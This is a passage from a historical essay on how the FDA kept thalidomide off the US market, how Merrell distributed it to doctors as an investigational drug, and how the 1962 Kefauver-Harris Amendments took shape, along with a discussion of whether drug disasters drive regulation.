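Kelsey herself objected to the clinical evidence. Merrell had sent reports from about thirty doctors, most of which were closer to testimonials than to studies. She thought the company's claims were "too glowing" for such evidence. The FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete. The company sent more material, and the reviewers found that incomplete too. In January 1961 they still had unanswered questions about the chemistry.

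On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from a doctor named Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, nerve damage that causes painful tingling in the hands and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. In some patients the damage looked permanent. The journal reached the FDA late, probably because of a postal strike, and Kelsey came across the letter while browsing in late January or early February. She did not think a simple sleeping pill should have this sort of side effect, and she asked Merrell for more evidence of safety.

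Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, had seen the letter at about the same time but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls. He went to Europe to investigate and reported that the problem was not serious and might come from a poor diet. Kelsey was not convinced. At her request, Merrell questioned some of the doctors testing the drug in the United States, and several more cases emerged. She later learned that European labels already carried a warning about neuritis. On 25 May 1961 she wrote to Murray that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not been open about it, a letter he thought slightly libellous.

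Merrell had meanwhile also argued that people could kill themselves with barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, but apparently not with thalidomide. Kelsey weighed this benefit against the drug's risks rather than judging safety alone. She saw some truth in the argument but did not think it outweighed the nerve damage and everything still unknown.

The nerve damage also led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. If a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult, she reasoned, it might also harm a fetus, which could be exposed for up to nine months. Doctors had recently learned that the antibiotic chloramphenicol could poison very small babies, whose livers could not break it down, and that some hormones used to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised female babies. Kelsey had also done research on quinine and embryos. Merrell's only study in pregnant women covered just the last part of pregnancy.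 The company was unwilling to do another but offered to print a warning on the label.

In September 1961 Merrell brought its clinical investigators to a meeting with the FDA. Some thought the agency was being obstructive, but their criticism stopped when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy and they realised there were no data. Murray argued that so many people had used the drug that any problem would have been noticed. By then the company was worried about missing a second Christmas, its best season for sedatives.

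The German pediatrician Widukind Lenz sent questionnaires to the parents of deformed babies, and about 20 percent of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked about the drug by name, the figure rose to half of the mothers. On 15 November 1961 he told Grünenthal that he suspected the drug was the cause, and two weeks later the company informed Merrell that it was withdrawing the drug from sale in Germany. Murray telephoned Kelsey with the news on 30 November. Merrell stopped its American trials but did not withdraw its application until 8 March 1962.

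For about eighteen months, the FDA told Merrell that its thalidomide application was incomplete. Merrell then withdrew the application, so the FDA never rejected it.

### Tablets for "investigation"

Many Americans took thalidomide anyway, because Merrell shipped it to doctors under the investigational exemption. The FDA could set conditions for such testing, but Junod notes that it did not use this power to regulate clinical trials until 1961. Merrell could therefore supply as many doctors as it liked without giving the agency their names.

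The company used the exemption to advertise the drug. Its salesmen told doctors that approval was close and that they did not need to worry much about records. An FDA memo from October 1962, which an American survivors' group quotes in *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, called the programme "a physician's sample promotion scheme". EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* states that most of the containers were labelled only with dosage instructions, and that no earlier experimental drug had gone to more than 200 physicians or 5,000 patients.

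Merrell eventually admitted that it had supplied 1,231 physicians. HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026) traces the usual figure of more than 2.5 million tablets to a Senate hearing. That is about 2,000 tablets per physician. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*, an episode of a podcast series on Kelsey, gives the government's patient counts from August 1962. On 7 August the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare put the number of patients at more than 15,000. Later that month the FDA raised it to nearly 20,000, of whom 3,760 were women of childbearing age and 624 were pregnant. Tantibanchachai's figure of "at least 207" pregnant patients may come from an earlier count.

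Kelsey knew about only thirty or forty of these doctors. When she asked Merrell to check for neuritis, her letter covered only doctors who had given the drug to patients for about four months, which gave the company an excuse not to mention the others. In December 1961 Merrell warned doctors not to give thalidomide to women who might be pregnant, but the American letter went to just 37 doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* The FDA assumed that these were the only doctors who had the drug.

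The FDA began to suspect otherwise in March 1962, when Merrell's withdrawal letter referred to a later and wider warning. On 6 April, Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had just investigated the deformities in Germany, showed Kelsey photographs and case histories. Five days later the FDA asked for the full list of doctors, which it received on 25 April. But it did not send inspectors to interview all of them until late July, after the *Washington Post* had put Kelsey's story on its front page. On 1 August, President John F. Kennedy told women to check their medicine cabinets.

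Kelsey explains that a recall on this scale takes time to organise. That could account for some weeks of the delay in 1962, but the agency had assigned almost all its field staff to the search for Elixir Sulfanilamide soon after learning of the first deaths. The delay is the weakest part of the FDA's record on thalidomide, because some women who still had the tablets were in early pregnancy.

The government never punished Merrell. The New York Times' *The Story of Thalidomide in the U.S., Told Through Documents* (2020), which draws on more than 1,300 pages of FDA files, reports that the agency referred 24 counts to the Department of Justice in July 1963, including a charge that Merrell had marketed an unapproved drug. In September 1964 the department decided that prosecution was "neither warranted nor desirable". Its letter stated that Merrell's product had deformed only one American baby,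 and someone wrote "Not correct" in the margin.

### How many victims

Estimates of the worldwide toll vary. *Time* reported close to 8,000 deformed babies in August 1962, and Tantibanchachai gives more than 10,000. Glauberman (1997), in *The Real Thalidomide Baby*, found newspaper totals of 8,000 in 1985, 12,000 in 1991 and 8,000 in 1993. Early counts were bound to be low because women who had taken the drug before its withdrawal were still giving birth in the summer of 1962. Most miscarriages and stillbirths also went unrecorded.

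The official count of American babies harmed by thalidomide is 17. According to the survivors' group, nine of the mothers had received samples in the United States, and the other eight had obtained the drug in Europe or from a relative who had travelled abroad. Kelsey never claimed that the count was complete. Doctors had handed out the tablets casually, sometimes to patients they did not see again, and more than a third of the doctors the FDA interviewed had not followed up with the patients who received them.

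The FDA was also collecting evidence for a prosecution, so it dropped some cases that would not help in court. In one of them, its investigators concluded that thalidomide had harmed the child, but the doctor had prescribed the drug to the mother's father, who gave it to her.

Jennifer Vanderbes, a journalist who wrote a book on the American victims, estimates in Scientific American's *Wonder Drug Explores Thalidomide’s Secret History and Harms in the U.S* that the drug injured a couple of hundred people in the United States, about 100 of whom are still alive. She says doctors passed tablets to colleagues who were not on Merrell's list, so many families cannot prove what the mother took. At one Cincinnati hospital, about five babies with similar limb defects were born in 1962 alone, though phocomelia also has other causes. The true number is very probably above 17, but nobody can now say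 by how much.

Canada gives a rough idea of what the FDA's delay prevented. Merrell sold Kevadon there for almost a year, until the Canadian authorities asked it to stop, and by August 1962 *Time* had reports of at least 56 deformed babies. The United States had about ten times as many people, so similar sales per person would have meant more than 500 cases, and probably more if the drug had gone on sale in late 1960, as Merrell hoped.

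### Was the delay an accident?

In *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson (2024) argue that the FDA does not deserve the credit it usually gets. They point out that the agency never rejected thalidomide and that doctors in Germany and Australia discovered the birth defects. They think the FDA would eventually have approved the drug. They also say Kelsey delayed the decision by repeatedly asking Merrell for more information, partly to hide that she had lost some of its papers.

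The story of the lost papers is weak. It comes from Solomon Steiner, and Hooper and Henderson say he worked with Kelsey at Lederle Laboratories after her long career at the FDA. But Kelsey stayed at the FDA until she was 90, and her memoir mentions only one connection with Lederle, a research fellowship from 1954 to 1957, before she joined the agency. Steiner also said that she avoided taking a stand on any drug, but she approved an enema at about the same time. Lost papers would not explain why Geismar and Oyama raised their own objections, or why Merrell's investigators had no data on pregnancy when they met the FDA a year later. Kelsey's memoir is also a recollection by an interested party, and she often qualifies it with "I think" or "as I recall", but it gives dates, letters and witnesses, while Hooper and Henderson give only Steiner's word.

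They are mostly right that Kelsey did not know about the birth defects. She writes that she was "very surprised" by the news from Germany, that her objections had been theoretical, and that she had not been thinking of missing limbs. But they go too far when they claim that FDA reviewers had no reason to suspect danger. Kelsey had a specific reason to worry about the fetus, and she had asked Merrell for evidence months before anyone announced a link.

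Luck played a large part. If Merrell had sent a careful application in September 1960, the drug could have gone on sale that November, before anyone at the FDA had read about neuritis or asked about pregnancy. Kelsey suspects that Merrell took so little care with its application because it expected easy approval for a drug that was already successful in Europe. In the autumn of 1961, Merrell and the FDA were still discussing a label warning that the drug's safety in pregnancy was unknown. If Lenz had made his discovery a year later, Kevadon might well have been on sale with that warning. Taussig, too, was convinced that the American system would have let thalidomide through.

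Hooper and Henderson are also right that Kelsey was simply waiting for more information from Merrell. But premarket review is meant to work this way. The FDA could keep thalidomide off the market without knowing what was wrong with it.

### Dependence on one reviewer

The O'Neill Institute, a health-law centre at Georgetown University, credits the country's escape "almost entirely to a single regulator", while Kelsey called it "really a team effort". Her description best fits the first months, when all three reviewers had objections. Her superiors also supported her when Merrell complained. But a firm can usually correct faults in its chemistry, and the animal studies had looked good apart from absorption. During 1961 the application stayed open mainly because of concerns about neuritis and use in pregnancy, and it was Kelsey who pressed Merrell on both.

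Another medical officer might have let the drug through. WETA, citing historians of the period, notes that reviewers often passed applications that relied on careless tests. The law also required Kelsey to renew her objection every time Merrell resubmitted, and physicians often left jobs in her office. If a successor had accepted the warning label or missed one deadline, Kevadon would have gone on sale.

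The FDA also relied on chance for its information. Kelsey learned of the nerve damage because she happened to browse a journal that reported it. Taussig contacted the agency because a doctor she had trained, John Nestor, worked there. She did not know that American doctors had been testing thalidomide.

After Merrell withdrew the application, Kelsey met company officials who wanted to know whether their representative had treated her harshly. She then wrote a memo to her superiors about the pressure some companies put on reviewers, and warned that a reviewer who did not want to quit might give in to it.

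## Why did Congress answer a safety disaster with a test of effectiveness?

When Merrell withdrew its thalidomide application in March 1962, the Senate was already considering a drug bill. Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, had introduced S. 1552 in 1961, mainly to make medicines cheaper, and proof of effectiveness was one of its many provisions. After the public learned about thalidomide, Congress rewrote this bill instead of starting a new one. This is largely why a dangerous but effective sedative led to a law best known for requiring proof that drugs work.

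### Hearings on the price of drugs

Kefauver chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly. He was investigating industries where a few large companies could set prices with little competition. In late 1959 he moved on from steel to prescription drugs. *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*, from the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, says he was convinced that the drug companies were fixing prices. His subcommittee found that 100 tablets of prednisone, a steroid, cost $1.75 if the doctor prescribed them by generic name, which any manufacturer can use, and $17.90 if the doctor named a heavily advertised brand.

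The question of effectiveness came up almost by accident. In the FDA interview *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, Swann recalls that a former drug company executive criticised the industry's advertising and then remarked that some of the products did not work. The hearings also covered misleading advertisements. One for a nitroglycerin product cited a medical journal article that praised a different form of the drug.

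Officials were interested in effectiveness too. In June 1960 the FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, told Kefauver's subcommittee that firms should have to show that new drugs were effective. The FDA by then belonged to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). On 1 July HEW's Secretary, Arthur Flemming, sent Congress a draft bill on factory inspection, reports of side effects, manufacturing controls and government testing of antibiotics. The bill left out effectiveness because the rest of the administration had not yet agreed to the idea. Theodore Ellenbogen, the HEW lawyer who drafted most of the department's drug bills, gave a long account of this period in an oral history, the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974).

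Ellenbogen insisted that HEW would have proposed all of this without Kefauver. But he resented the senator for taking over the department's ideas, and in a 1960 memo he described the draft as submitted on a "crash" basis. Kefauver had probably at least hurried the department.

### What S. 1552 contained

The most disputed parts of the bill concerned patents. A patent gave a firm the sole right to make its drug for 17 years. Kefauver wanted to cut this to three years for prescription drugs, counted from the patent application or, for a new drug, from the date the FDA cleared it. After that, the firm would have to license the drug to any qualified manufacturer for an 8 percent royalty. The bill also denied patents to modified or combined versions of existing drugs unless the Secretary of HEW found that they had significantly greater therapeutic value.

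Other provisions would have:

- required a federal licence for every manufacturer of prescription drugs;
- standardised generic names and printed them on labels as prominently as the brand name;
- sent every doctor in the country full information about each drug;
- required firms to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe;
- extended the government's batch testing to all antibiotics.

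The effectiveness requirement suited a bill about prices because money spent on a drug that doesn't work is wasted. It also helped doctors compare an advertised brand with a cheaper product.

HEW supported much of the bill but avoided the patent question. Ellenbogen later paraphrased its official report on the bill as "yes, but no!" The department had no expertise in patents, and he feared that companies would do less research if they lost most of their monopoly. He wanted to quote the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which was sympathetic to Kefauver's aim, but the council refused to let its advice become public.

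Licensing manufacturers also posed a practical problem. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, argued that closing a company was too severe a punishment for officials to use. He remembered a firm that had concealed the deaths of two hogs in tests of an animal medicine. The government could have revoked its licence but would not put it out of business for that.

### The weaker bill of June 1962

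President Kennedy asked Congress for stronger drug laws in a message on consumer protection in March 1962. A month later he wrote to James Eastland, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which was considering S. 1552. By then the committee's patent subcommittee had decided that compulsory licensing needed more study. In his *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* (1962), Kennedy accepted this and urged the committee to pass the rest of the bill. Among other additions, he wanted firms to report the adverse effects of new drugs and HEW to be able to withdraw its approval if it had a substantial doubt about a drug's safety or effectiveness. He made these requests three months before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

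In June, Eastland arranged for HEW officials to negotiate with lawyers for the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, the trade body of the large prescription-drug companies. He did not invite Kefauver. Ellenbogen, who took part, objected to the common description of the talks as "secret", but he had asked Eastland's staff to include Kefauver and thought leaving him out was a mistake.

The industry was willing to accept some legislation, partly because two years of hearings had damaged its reputation. Its lawyers agreed to a test of effectiveness on the condition that the FDA could demand no more than "substantial evidence". Ellenbogen thought this phrase was rather weak, but he also doubted his department's stricter position, which might keep a drug from doctors altogether if experts disagreed about it. He thought of the physicians who had laughed at Louis Pasteur. The two sides also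 argued over manufacturing standards. HEW wanted to issue binding regulations, while the industry wanted courts to be free to disagree with them.

When the Judiciary Committee met the following Monday, Kefauver found amendments he had not seen. They replaced the licensing of manufacturers with simple registration and kept automatic effectiveness, the 1938 rule that let a firm sell a drug if the government did not object in time. The committee also removed the remaining patent provision on modified drugs. Kefauver went to the Senate floor and attacked his colleagues. Even the senators were unsure of HEW's position, because its representatives had told people they could live with the amendments but had not formally endorsed them.

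### After the *Washington Post* story

Kefauver's staff knew about Frances Kelsey's work on thalidomide and gave the story to the *Washington Post*. Capital & Main identifies the reporter as Morton Mintz, whose front-page article of 15 July 1962 was headlined "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". Helen Taussig had already told Congress about the birth defects that spring, but only a few newspapers had reported it.

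On 3 August, two days after he warned women to check their medicine cabinets, Kennedy sent Eastland amendments to strengthen S. 1552. The covering note, *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962), called them "essential". Ellenbogen had drafted nearly all of them. HEW and the industry negotiated again, this time with Kefauver's chief economist, John Blair, present. Kefauver was so pleased with the result that he repeatedly praised the committee he had attacked in June.

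Hooper and Henderson write that Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak within a few weeks. But in his April letter, Kennedy already supported most of the bill and asked for more. The main provision he was willing to postpone was compulsory licensing, and he still supported the patent provision on modified drugs.

The House sponsor was Oren Harris of Arkansas, so people often call the law the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the revised bill included provisions the FDA had written to prevent another thalidomide disaster, and Congress passed it unanimously.

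Kefauver got the effectiveness requirement, the testing of all antibiotics and most of what he wanted on drug names, although the generic name only had to be half as large as the brand name. Manufacturers had to register but did not need a licence. They were required to send full information to doctors only if the doctors asked for it in writing. As *Orphans in the Market* notes, Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. The only remaining provision on patents required HEW to answer the Patent Office's questions about drugs. TIME's *New Drug Law* (1962) predicted that the law would not lower any prices and might raise some by a few cents.

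The bill also left out the controls Kennedy had requested on barbiturates and amphetamines. The Congressional Record (1962) for 23 August shows Senator Thomas Dodd introducing them as a separate bill, with Kefauver as a cosponsor.

### Approval and the 180-day period

President Kennedy signed Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* on 10 October 1962. The most important procedural change was that the FDA had to affirmatively approve a drug before it could be sold, so a missed review deadline would now delay the drug instead of releasing it.

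The Secretary of HEW had 180 days from filing to approve an application or offer the firm a hearing. The two sides could agree to a longer period, and the Act set no penalty for missing the deadline. A firm that wanted a hearing had 30 days to request one, and the hearing had to begin within another 90 days. If the Secretary used all 180 days, the hearing might not begin until day 300. The Act did not limit the length of the hearing, but it required a decision within 90 days of the date for final written arguments. A firm that lost could appeal to a federal court of appeals, whereas appeals under the 1938 Act had gone to a district court.

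### What counted as substantial evidence

Congress kept the 1938 Act's four grounds for refusing an application, all about safety and manufacturing, and added two. The Secretary also had to refuse an application if the proposed label was false or misleading, or if the firm lacked substantial evidence that the drug would have the effect the label claimed.

The industry's lawyers had wanted "substantial evidence" as a limit on what the FDA could demand. In American administrative law, the phrase usually describes a fairly low standard, met by enough evidence to support a reasonable conclusion even if other evidence points the other way. But the final Act required the evidence to consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" (studies in patients), by experts with the scientific training and experience to judge the drug's effectiveness. The results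 had to be strong enough for such experts to "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug worked as its label claimed.

This definition was strict about methods but more lenient about agreement among experts. A thousand letters from satisfied doctors would not be enough, because a doctor who gives every patient the new drug cannot tell whether they would have recovered without it. Casual reports of the kind Goodrich had described could no longer support an application by themselves. But a firm could meet the standard if good studies could responsibly persuade qualified experts, even if others remained doubtful. This partly answered Ellenbogen's worry about Pasteur.

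The Act did not mention placebos, random assignment or a minimum number of patients, so the FDA had to work out what "adequate and well-controlled" meant in practice. A firm had to show that its drug did what the label claimed, but not that it worked better than an existing drug, or even as well. Kefauver's patent clause would have required that comparison for modified drugs, but the final Act left it out.

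### Human testing

The 1938 Act had left almost all the conditions on its exemption for investigational drugs to regulations. The 1962 Act listed some that the Secretary could impose. Before testing a drug on people, a firm might have to submit reports of animal and other preclinical tests adequate to justify the human tests. It might also have to keep records of the results, report them to the government, and get a signed agreement from each investigator to supervise the patients and not pass the drug to other doctors.

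These conditions were optional, but another, on consent, was mandatory. The Secretary had to require firms to get investigators to promise that they would tell patients a drug was experimental and obtain their consent. Investigators could skip this if they themselves thought it was not feasible or, in their professional judgment, was against the patient's interests.

### Reports of harm and withdrawal

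Once a drug was on sale, its manufacturer had to keep records of clinical experience with it and report them as the Secretary required. A firm that failed to do so committed an offence and could also lose its approval.

The Act made it easier to remove a drug from the market. Under the 1938 law, the Secretary usually had to show that the drug was unsafe. Now the Secretary could withdraw approval if new evidence, considered together with the old, meant that the drug was no longer "shown to be safe", or if new information left it without substantial evidence of effectiveness. Under either ground, it was still not enough for an official to reread the original file and decide that a colleague had been too generous.

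A firm normally had to be given the chance of a hearing before its drug's approval could be withdrawn. But if a drug was an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary could suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards. Congress did not let him delegate this power to the FDA's commissioner. The power was much narrower than *TIME* suggested when it reported that the FDA could now summarily withdraw any drug that turned out to be unsafe or ineffective.

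### Factories and advertising

The Act treated a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow "current good manufacturing practice", even if the government found nothing wrong with the drug itself. Inspectors could therefore act against a badly run factory before it produced a bad batch. They also gained access to the records of prescription-drug factories, except for most financial, pricing, personnel and sales information. At Ellenbogen's suggestion, Congress let them see shipment records, which show where a dangerous product has gone.

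Every drug manufacturer had to register each year, and the FDA had to inspect each registered factory at least once every two years. Ellenbogen said this idea came from the industry. The large companies complained that inspectors visited them constantly and wanted the small "bathtub" manufacturers to get the same attention. Ellenbogen doubted that registration gave the FDA much that it needed.

Congress also moved authority over prescription-drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA, settling a dispute that, according to the FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments*, had held up the 1938 Act. Advertisements to doctors now had to give the drug's generic name, its ingredients, and a brief summary of its side effects, its effectiveness and reasons not to use it. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the FDA could not require firms to get its approval before publishing an advertisement.

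The effectiveness requirement and affirmative approval applied to new drugs as soon as Kennedy signed the Act. The provisions on human testing, reports of harm and manufacturing practice took effect on 1 May 1963.

| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| What a firm had to show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness for the uses on the label |
| Time for review | 60 days, or up to 180 if the Secretary postponed | 180 days, or longer if the firm agreed |
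| If the government did nothing | The firm could sell the drug | The firm could not sell the drug |
| Grounds for refusal | Four, on safety and manufacturing | The same four, plus lack of substantial evidence and a false or misleading label |
| Testing on people | Only by qualified experts, with other conditions left to regulations | Patient consent, with exceptions; the Secretary could also require prior animal tests, signed agreements and reports |
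| Harm after sale | No duty to report in the Act | Firms had to keep records and report as regulations required |
| Removal from sale | False statement in the application, or evidence that the drug was unsafe | Also new evidence that undermined the proof of safety or effectiveness; immediate suspension for an imminent hazard |
| Factories | The FDA considered manufacturing methods when it reviewed an application | Good manufacturing practice for all drugs, annual registration, and inspection every two years |
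| Prescription-drug advertising | Federal Trade Commission | FDA |

### Did the law fit the disaster?

Hooper and Henderson argue that Kefauver's bill "had almost nothing to do with the thalidomide tragedy". Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it was unsafe. The FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs since the 1938 Act, and it had kept thalidomide off the market. If that Act was enough to stop thalidomide, it is hard to see why the disaster justified a new test of effectiveness.

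They add that the new rules might not have revealed the danger anyway, and quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who believe that thalidomide could have passed review even under the 1962 law. Laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defects, and a typical application of the time covered too few births for a pattern to be obvious. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* similarly notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most, so tests on them would have given false reassurance. *TIME* expected the new animal tests to include pregnant animals, but the Act never mentions pregnancy.

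They are probably right about detection, but Merrell's original application would have had much more trouble under the 1962 law. It relied on doctors' testimonials, which were not well-controlled investigations, so Merrell would have had to run proper trials first. Thalidomide did work as a sedative and might well have passed them, but the trials would have taken time, and the news from Germany came only fourteen months after Merrell applied. The effectiveness test would have helped by delaying approval, even though it would not have shown that the drug was dangerous.

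A better defence of the test is that few useful medicines are harmless, and nobody can judge whether a drug's risks are acceptable without knowing its benefits. Kelsey had already weighed thalidomide's nerve damage against the advantage Merrell claimed for it over barbiturates. Hooper and Henderson themselves point out that doctors now use thalidomide for skin conditions caused by leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a cancer. The drug is no safer than it was in 1961, but permanent nerve damage may be a risk worth taking to treat cancer, though not to get to sleep. Under the 1938 Act, reviewers had to decide whether a drug was safe enough but had no right to good evidence of its benefits.

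Hooper and Henderson reply that doctors and patients can find out for themselves whether a drug works, since even a successful trial cannot guarantee that the drug will help a particular person. But they concede that when a patient takes a drug and gets better, nobody knows whether the drug caused the improvement. That is a good reason to want controlled trials, but whether the government should forbid sales until a firm has done them also depends on how many useful drugs the requirement delays or prevents.

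The objection also focuses too much on effectiveness. Affirmative approval was directly connected to thalidomide, because Merrell could have sold the drug if Kelsey's office had missed one deadline. The conditions on human testing were too, because the American victims whose mothers got the drug in the United States were harmed by unapproved tablets that Merrell had distributed for "investigation". Clarke writes in *50 Years Ago* that companies routinely sent doctors new drugs to try out. Merrell did this on an unusually large scale, and the FDA did not know who most of the doctors were.

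With those conditions in force, the FDA could have required Merrell to report which doctors had thalidomide. It could then have warned them in December 1961 instead of waiting until April 1962 for a list. The signed agreements would have discouraged doctors from handing tablets to colleagues. The FDA could have imposed some of these conditions under the 1938 Act but had not, so the gap was partly in its own regulations. The 1962 Act did not require the FDA to impose them either, except on consent, and it did not limit the number of doctors or patients in a test.

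The effectiveness requirement fits the disaster less well than the testing rules do because it began as an earlier proposal. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that attention to one harmful drug can hide the institutional history behind a reform. Much of the 1962 reform had been proposed two years earlier, when Larrick asked for proof of effectiveness and Flemming's draft of July 1960 included manufacturing controls and reports of harm.

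## Would Congress have acted without the disasters?

Senator Copeland had been revising his food and drug bills for four years when the first patients died from the elixir in Tulsa, and the FDA had asked for a test of effectiveness two years before most Americans heard of thalidomide. Popular histories still give the disasters most of the credit. According to the History News Network article *Don't limit the powers of the FDA*, outcry over the elixir helped bring about the 1938 Act, and in 1962 "the impetus for reform was tragedy" again.

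The claim that Congress acted because of the disasters could mean that, without the deaths, it would never have passed the laws, would have passed them later, or would have passed weaker ones. The evidence is much better for some of these readings than for others.

### Explanations of the 1938 Act

Carpenter and Sin examine the claim for the 1938 Act in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). They note that scholars now routinely trace regulatory laws to crises, and quote Lawrence Rothenberg's summary of the usual story, in which "public opinion becomes energized by some dramatic event" and the outcry pushes elected officials to regulate. The main rival explanation is capture theory, which holds that regulation tends to serve the firms it governs, for example by burdening their smaller competitors. Carpenter and Sin's archival sources include the papers of Copeland, the FDA,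 the Secretary of Agriculture, the congressional committees and the American Medical Association.

Capture theory explains this case poorly. Cavers, who helped draft the first bill, thought that some branches of the food and drug industries stood to gain from stricter rules, but that their fear of new burdens outweighed the gain. Important parts of the trade would probably have supported a law, but only a considerably milder one.

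The story of an aroused public also has problems, because there was little public demand for this particular law. Cavers suspected that only a small fraction of Americans knew about the new Act. Five months after it passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. The elixir may well have horrified people who paid no attention to Congress, and members of Congress may have feared being blamed for a second poisoning.

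Carpenter's later history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), puts more weight on the agency itself. Melnick's review, *Power to the People or to the Professionals* (2011), says that FDA officials deliberately used the poisonings to revive a stalled bill and win policies they had long wanted. They also influenced which victims the public heard about. In another review, the Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Keith Whittington describes how the press at first played the deaths down as a story about black southerners treating venereal disease. Agriculture Secretary Wallace then distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after her mother gave her the elixir for strep throat. His report to Congress included a photograph and a letter from the mother. *Drugs that will take little lives*, from MDDUS, a British organisation that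 defends doctors, adds that the report presented the deaths as avoidable and called for a change in the law.

The two reviewers disagree about who the victims were. Melnick writes that black men with venereal disease were by far the largest group. Whittington calls the early press reports inaccurate, because the firm had sold the elixir nationally for many ailments. About a third of the dead were children, which fits Whittington's account better, but neither gives a count. In any case, the photograph showed a danger any parent could recognise.

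In the case of premarket review, Melnick goes too far in rejecting the familiar account that outside shocks shaped the FDA. The 1933 bill, which FDA officials helped to write, did not include such review, and Wallace asked for it only after the sulfanilamide deaths. Carpenter himself says of premarket approval, in WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, that "what led to it most was the sulfanilamide tragedy".

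### Would a law have passed anyway?

It is harder to tell whether Congress would have passed any law without the deaths. Ballentine writes that the two sides had resolved most of their arguments by 1937 and that the deaths "hastened" the Act. Junod thinks it is hard to say when, or even whether, the Act would have passed without public support. But Cavers saw little reason at any point in the five years to doubt that some law would pass.

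The record mostly supports Cavers. Both houses had passed a version of the bill by June 1936, with no disaster to prompt them, before the dispute over advertising stopped it. Congress began settling that dispute through another bill before anyone took the elixir. In March 1937 the Senate passed a bill to strengthen the Federal Trade Commission. Clarence Lea, who chaired the House committee that was also considering Copeland's bill, planned to expand the Senate's bill to include powers over food, drug and cosmetic advertising. Cavers says this effort began before the 1937 regular session ended, and the elixir went on sale that September. In March 1938 the Senate accepted the expanded bill, which removed the main obstacle of 1936.

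Congress would probably have passed a food and drug law within a few years even without the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. The strongest claim about their effect is that they led Congress to add safety review to the law.

### Bills that were ready

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave a more general account of how shocking events lead to laws. He argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years while few people in power are interested. Occasionally a crisis or a change of government opens what he called a policy window, a short period in which advocates can present their proposal as the answer to a problem that has suddenly become urgent. If they have no proposal ready, attention may move on before they can write one.

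In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland called the events that open such windows "focusing events". They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. Birkland found that their effect depends partly on whether an organised group is ready to use them.

The elixir fits this description well. A bill was waiting in a House committee, the FDA had been asking for more power since 1933, and Copeland and Representative Chapman were willing sponsors. Anyone could understand a story about a medicine for sore throats that killed children. But nobody had prepared the most important provision, the one on new drugs. Copeland and Chapman wrote their bills for it after the deaths, although the Biologics Control Act of 1902 offered a precedent. The bill already in committee mattered because it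 gave the new provision a quick way into law.

More of the 1962 law had been drafted before the scandal, so it is easier to see what thalidomide changed. The Senate committee's June bill, written a month before the *Washington Post* story, already contained a test of effectiveness but still let drugs go on sale unless the FDA objected. The requirement for affirmative approval was added only after the story broke. Congress might never have passed the June bill, but if it had, the United States would have had an effectiveness test without the thalidomide scandal. The disaster probably did more to bring about affirmative approval than to bring about the effectiveness test, which is what the law is known for.

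Melnick makes the related argument that the 1962 law merely gave legal backing to a power the FDA was already using. The agency had maintained that it could not judge a drug's safety apart from its intended use, and that a use made sense only if the drug worked for it. Melnick's argument understates the change because, as Whittington notes, opponents had argued that effectiveness was a medical decision outside the FDA's authority, and the law settled that dispute in the agency's favour.

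### How a disaster abroad became American news

In 1962 the advocates helped to create the event that opened Kingdon's window, although his model may suggest that such events come from outside and advocates simply wait for them. Few Americans had heard of the birth defects until Kefauver's staff, whose bill was in trouble, gave the story to the *Post*. Thalidomide became a focusing event in Birkland's sense only then, about eight months after its withdrawal in Germany. The staff would have had less reason to publicise the story if they hadn't had a stalled bill to rescue.

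Most of the harm had also happened abroad. Because the FDA had kept the drug off the market, the near miss might even have persuaded Congress that the 1938 Act was good enough. Whittington writes that the agency instead exploited this success to win new powers. Newspapers helped by treating Frances Kelsey as a heroine. And Merrell's tablets were still in American homes, which made the disaster much harder to ignore than one with no American patients would have been.

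The amount of harm in a country does not by itself explain how strict its law became. Thalidomide injured far more children in West Germany than in the United States, but West Germany did not require proof of effectiveness before sale until it passed a new drug law in 1976.

### Drug harms that brought no comparable law

The diet drug dinitrophenol is the best comparison with the elixir. It caused deaths and cataracts while Copeland's bills were before Congress and the FDA was asking for more power. Both were also true in 1937, when the elixir killed people, but Congress did not act after the dinitrophenol injuries.

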